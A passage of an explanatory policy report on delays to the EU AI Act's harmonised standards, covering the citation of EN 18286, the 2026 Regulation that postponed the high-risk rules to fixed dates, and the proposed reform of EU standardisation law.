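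The measures did not produce a full set of standards by the autumn of 2026. The iTeh Standards catalogue lists 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date for the cybersecurity standard, just after the target period and less than seven weeks before the Commission's request expires. If other drafts take longer, the Commission will presumably have to extend the request again.

### EN 18286, from Article 17 to the Official Journal

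The quality management standard has gone through the whole process. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have written policies and procedures on matters such as design, testing, data management, risk management and reporting serious incidents. Providers must also say who in the company is responsible for what. The Commission asked for a standard covering everything in the article, including how providers monitor their systems after sale.

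With ISO/IEC 42001 ruled out, JTC 21 wrote a European standard in the working group led by Small Business Standards. The draft, prEN 18286, became the first of the AI Act's harmonised standards to enter public enquiry, on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. CEN and CENELEC were already preparing to launch the enquiry when they announced the October measures.

CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. BSI, the British standards body, announced its publication on 24 July in *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). On 30 July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called it the first standard published in support of the Act. It applies to providers in every sector.

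The Commission then cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, gives 19 October, which is when the Commission announced the citation. The citation came 94 days after adoption and 82 days after BSI's announcement.

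The process took almost 41 months from the first request to citation. About 29 months passed before the public enquiry began, more than eight between then and adoption, and about three between adoption and citation. The Commission's final check was therefore not the main cause of delay for this standard. Its earlier interventions, including the February 2025 review, fell within the drafting period, so these figures cannot show how much time they added or saved.

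The citation concerns only quality management, and even its effect on Article 17 is debatable. In its 2025 request, the European Commission described the Act's presumption of conformity as covering the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which would exclude Article 17. European Parliament Research describes the presumption more broadly, as covering the "corresponding requirements and obligations". On the narrower reading, following the standard would be good evidence of a proper quality management system but would not shift the burden of proof.

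Citation also affects public access. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) offers EN 18286 for sale as a PDF. But the Commission's argument against releasing drafts, that they have no legal effect, no longer applies to EN 18286. The Commission had already acknowledged in its 2025 request that people might request the finished standards under EU access-to-documents law.

EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard for the Act when European Parliament Research updated its timeline on 21 October 2026. JTC 21's other publications include technical reports on data governance and environmentally sustainable AI, and EN 18274, a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. None of these fills the gaps in the Commission's list, so providers still have no cited standard for the requirements for the AI system itself, from risk management to cybersecurity.

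## How did the delay change the AI Act's dates and the EU's rules on standards?

By the autumn of 2025 the standards had missed both of their deadlines, and most of the high-risk rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would have made their start date depend on when the standards or other help for providers became available.

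### A start date tied to standards

Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, describes how the proposal would have worked. The Commission would first confirm that harmonised standards or other compliance tools were available. A countdown would then begin, with a different length for each kind of high-risk system:

- For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the rules would start six months later, and on 2 December 2027 at the latest.
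- For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, listed in Annex I, they would start 12 months later, and on 2 August 2028 at the latest.

The 2024 Act set dates of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for products. The longest possible delay was 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for products. The Commission could have started the countdown without a full set of standards, because guidance or common specifications could also count as support. It would have had considerable discretion over the date.

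The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were "technical in nature". Niestadt points out that the Commission's own guidelines call for one whenever it has a choice between policy options. The Commission had a choice here, since it could simply have proposed new dates.

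### How Parliament and the Council fixed the dates

IMCO and LIBE shared the file, as they had the original Act. Their rapporteurs were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right EPP, and Michael McNamara, co-chair of the working group on the Act. According to PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline* (2026), they took up the file on 21 January 2026. They agreed that "a postponement of the application date is necessary", because the standards, guidelines and assessment bodies were late. But they wanted to write the dates into the law instead of waiting for a Commission decision.

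The Council adopted its position on 13 March, five days before the committees voted, and both texts set fixed deadlines, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The two institutions therefore agreed on this point before they started negotiating. In its press release on the plenary vote, the European Parliament presented the change as a way to give companies clarity.

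| Date in 2026 | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 18 March | IMCO and LIBE adopt their report | 101 for, 9 against, 8 abstentions |
| 26 March | Full Parliament adopts its position | 569 for, 45 against, 23 abstentions |
| 7 May | Parliament and Council negotiators reach a deal | Provisional agreement |
| 2 June | IMCO and LIBE approve the deal | 93 for, 4 against, 15 abstentions |
| 16 June | Full Parliament adopts the agreed text | Adopted |
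| 29 June | Council adopts it | Adopted |

Agence Europe reported the committee votes in *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted* and *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started.

The fixed dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the same as the latest possible dates in the Commission's proposal. Parliament and the Council kept the maximum delay but ruled out an earlier start. Under the proposal, the rules for listed uses could have started earlier if the Commission had confirmed before 2 June 2027 that enough support was available. Fixing the dates made it easier for companies to plan but removed the chance of earlier protection for the public.

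### What still applies

The EU's Regulation postpones the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. These cover how systems are classified, the requirements they must meet, and the duties of providers and of organisations that use the systems. The delay therefore applies to the duties of an employer that uses a high-risk recruitment tool as well as those of the tool's provider.

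Most other parts of the Act kept their dates. The original bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The general start date is still 2 August 2026, and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system applies from then. Providers whose systems were generating synthetic images, audio, video or text before that date had until 2 December 2026 to mark the output as artificial. A new ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material also took effect on 2 December 2026.

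The Regulation did not postpone the later section of the high-risk chapter that contains the articles on harmonised standards and common specifications. The Commission can therefore still use Article 41 to write common specifications before the high-risk rules start, if it meets the conditions.

The Regulation does not set a new deadline for the standards. Its preamble says only that the Commission should have support measures in place "in due time". The Regulation also gives the standardisation organisations more work. The new documents meant to help firms comply with the AI Act and older product laws together should build on harmonised standards already cited under both. For most of the AI Act's requirements, no harmonised standards have been cited yet.

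The Regulation takes AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act and requires the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until AI standards or common specifications exist under that law, manufacturers can rely on those adopted for the AI Act. A delay in JTC 21's work could therefore affect machinery makers too.

### The dates for a recruitment tool

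Software that sorts CVs for employers falls under Annex III, and the European Commission gives it as an example of a high-risk use.

| Law or proposal | Start of the high-risk rules | Effect of late standards on the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Act | 2 August 2026 | None |
| 2025 proposal | Six months after the Commission confirms support, at latest 2 December 2027 | Could postpone it, up to the latest date |
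| 2026 Regulation | 2 December 2027 | None |

Under the proposal, if the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that support was available, the rules would have applied to this company from 1 September 2027. The Regulation gives it three more months, whatever happens to the standards.

The date the company first sells the software matters even more. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the rules started, unless their design later changes significantly. If the company launches its tool in March 2027, the 2024 Act would have required it to comply from the first sale. Because the Regulation moves the start date to 2 December 2027, the company can keep selling the tool after that date without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

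According to the preamble, one unit sold in time is enough to cover later units of the same type and model. Software usually changes often, so whether the tool stays covered will depend largely on which updates count as significant. If the tool is intended for public authorities, the company must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Regulation did not change that date.

The postponement works as an open-ended exemption for some systems. It gives companies a reason to launch them before December 2027, and perhaps to avoid redesigning them afterwards.

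### The case for and against postponement

Supporters of a delay argued that companies could not prepare properly without knowing what authorities would accept as proof of compliance. SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted the start date linked to the availability of standards and official guidance. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA asked for a full year after the standards were in place. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, also supported matching the deadlines to the standards.

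But not all business groups supported the Commission's mechanism. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported a delay but asked for fixed dates, and proposed the two that ended up in the Regulation. A conditional start suits a small firm that fears having to comply without a standard, but a large company planning product launches may care more about knowing the date. Parliament and the Council set fixed dates, as CCIA Europe wanted, so SMEunited did not get its guarantee. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, the rules will start anyway unless legislators change the law again.

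Non-governmental organisations and members of the public who answered the Commission's consultation disputed the need to revise the timetable. Civil society groups and trade unions had called for a halt to any attempt to reopen the AI Act. The consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about the delay and several other parts of the proposal, which it thought went far beyond "targeted modification".

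The Act supports their objection because it makes standards voluntary. Providers could have prepared without them, and many had known the August 2026 date for two years. Delay also makes the people the rules should protect wait longer for that protection. The European Commission itself considers existing law insufficient for AI, partly because it can be hard to find out why a system reached a decision, and therefore hard to tell whether it treated a job applicant unfairly.

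The fact that standards are voluntary is a weaker argument against the delay for some systems than for others. A recruitment software company can assess its own product with or without a cited standard, but a provider of biometric systems needs a notified body if there is no cited standard. The same can be true of AI in products such as toys. Member states were also late in setting up the system for appointing notified bodies, so some providers could have faced a compulsory check with nobody available to carry it out. This is a good reason to delay the rules for those systems, but a weaker reason to delay the rules for recruitment tools by 16 months.

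Many of the experts writing the standards work for companies that would benefit from a later start. Under the Commission's proposal, slow drafting could have delayed the rules, although only up to the latest date. There is no evidence that anyone in JTC 21 deliberately slowed the work, but fixed dates are safer because they reduce the incentive to do so. Some incentive remains, since the EU has now postponed the rules once and companies may expect it to postpone them again.

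### An eight-year average?

Slow standard-setting was a political problem before the AI Act's timetable began to slip, and the delay added a prominent example to the European Commission's existing case. The Commission's *Commission seeks views future european standardisation* (2025) traces the reform of Regulation 1025/2012 to an announcement in January 2025, three months before the first deadline for the AI standards. *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*, from KAN, a German body that deals with workplace safety standards, reports that the Commission's single market strategy then named slow standard-setting as one of the "Terrible Ten" barriers to trade within the EU.

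IMCO discussed the subject with Stéphane Séjourné, the Commission's executive vice-president for industrial strategy, on 24 March 2026, two days before the plenary vote on the AI dates. Participants were concerned that a standard takes eight years on average to develop. CEN and CENELEC disputed that figure in *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market*. They pointed to the Commission's 2025 evaluation, which found an average of 6.1 years from the Commission's request to citation. By their own count for 2024, drafting a harmonised standard took 3.1 years if it was European in origin and 4.4 years if it was based on international work.

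CEN and CENELEC used the longer figure to argue that the Commission shares responsibility, since it writes the requests and assesses the results. Their argument is fair, but the two sets of figures come from different sources, so the gap between them does not measure the Commission's share. CEN and CENELEC also admitted that the process was still too slow.

The first AI deadline was very ambitious by these measures. The Commission had allowed just under two years for standards on a new subject, although an ordinary European standard took more than three years to draft. EN 18286, the quality management standard, was late but was still cited much sooner than the 6.1-year average.

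### Common specifications for other products

Another way to deal with late standards is to make it easier for the Commission to write the rules itself. In 2025 the Commission proposed this for laws on cableways, protective equipment, gas appliances, machinery, batteries and ecodesign. The bill, 2025/0134(COD), is part of a simplification package known as Omnibus IV. The bill's aim, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), is to provide a uniform fallback when harmonised standards are not available. It also moves paperwork such as declarations of conformity into electronic form.

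IMCO adopted its report in February 2026, with Reinier Van Lanschot, a Dutch member of the Greens group, as rapporteur. On 12 March, in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Council of the EU circulated a four-column table, the usual working document for comparing the institutions' positions in negotiations. A later Council text, still a proposal, dropped the bill's changes to a general law on accreditation but kept all six product laws.

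The bill does not amend the AI Act, which keeps its own conditions for common specifications. The bill could still affect AI in machinery, because the machinery law is to contain the main requirements for such AI.

The Commission had presented common specifications as a stopgap, because its wider reform would come too late to solve the immediate problems. Kommerskollegium, the Swedish trade agency, warned that extending them before the wider reform could create fragmentation and uncertainty, and wanted the two coordinated. Its concern is reasonable, since the reform also changes the rules on common specifications and companies could have to adapt twice.

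### The October 2026 proposal

The Commission proposed that wider reform on 6 October 2026. The new regulation would replace Regulation 1025/2012 entirely. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) lists the main ways in which it would speed up the work:

- The Commission's requests would have clearer deadlines.
- Common specifications would remain a fallback, with clearer rules on their use.
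- Interim documents could help companies show conformity before a full standard is ready.
- The Commission could make more use of technical specifications from outside the European system.
- Other standards developers could contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised.

The Commission expects these changes to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. It puts the savings at €300 million a year, as Bonini reported in *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento* (2026).

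Even at the new average of four years, a standard started at the first AI request would be finished in May 2027, about two years after the first deadline and too late for the AI Act's original timetable. Clearer deadlines would probably not have helped much either, since the standardisation organisations missed the ones already in the AI requests. Interim documents look more useful. If the Commission could have recognised an early specification on logging, for example, providers could have used it while the experts finished the standard. As with the October 2025 shortcut, the risk is that companies come to rely on a flawed text.

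The proposal would also strengthen the duties of European and national standards bodies to involve small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. It would add transparency and accountability requirements, which are relevant to the complaints about JTC 21 that reached the Ombudsman. Following the Court of Justice's rulings, dedicated repositories would give the public free access to standards developed under EU law. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) also mentions a new Expert Centre on European Standardisation, which would provide "strategic steering" and coordinate policy.

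EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) carries a joint statement from Small Business Standards, SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation, which represent small firms. They supported citing technical specifications, which could give small firms a presumption of conformity sooner. But they feared that the proposal would limit their role to standards that support EU laws, leaving out those that firms use for purely commercial reasons. They also worried that free access would draw money away from small firms' participation, and that common specifications and newly designated standards developers would fragment the system. They wanted the Commission to use both only as a last resort.

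OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software, was more enthusiastic. Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), written on its behalf, welcomed the proposal and argued that the 2012 law had adapted poorly to fast-moving technologies, particularly software. Open-source communities may find it easier to contribute to standards if the system relies less on the traditional standards bodies.

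Before the proposal appeared, the consumer organisation ANEC asked for focused amendments instead of an overhaul, according to CEN and CENELEC's summary, *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*. ANEC warned that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or quality. It also wanted a permanent Commission team, with expertise in several fields, to check standards against the law and fundamental rights. Strategic steering by an expert centre would not be enough to meet that demand.

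The proposal now goes to Parliament and the Council, which can both amend it. IMCO will probably lead the work in Parliament, because its remit includes standardisation law and it handled the 2022 reform. On 3 December 2026, Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) still called for changes to the Commission's text, on behalf of the same three organisations that had responded in October.
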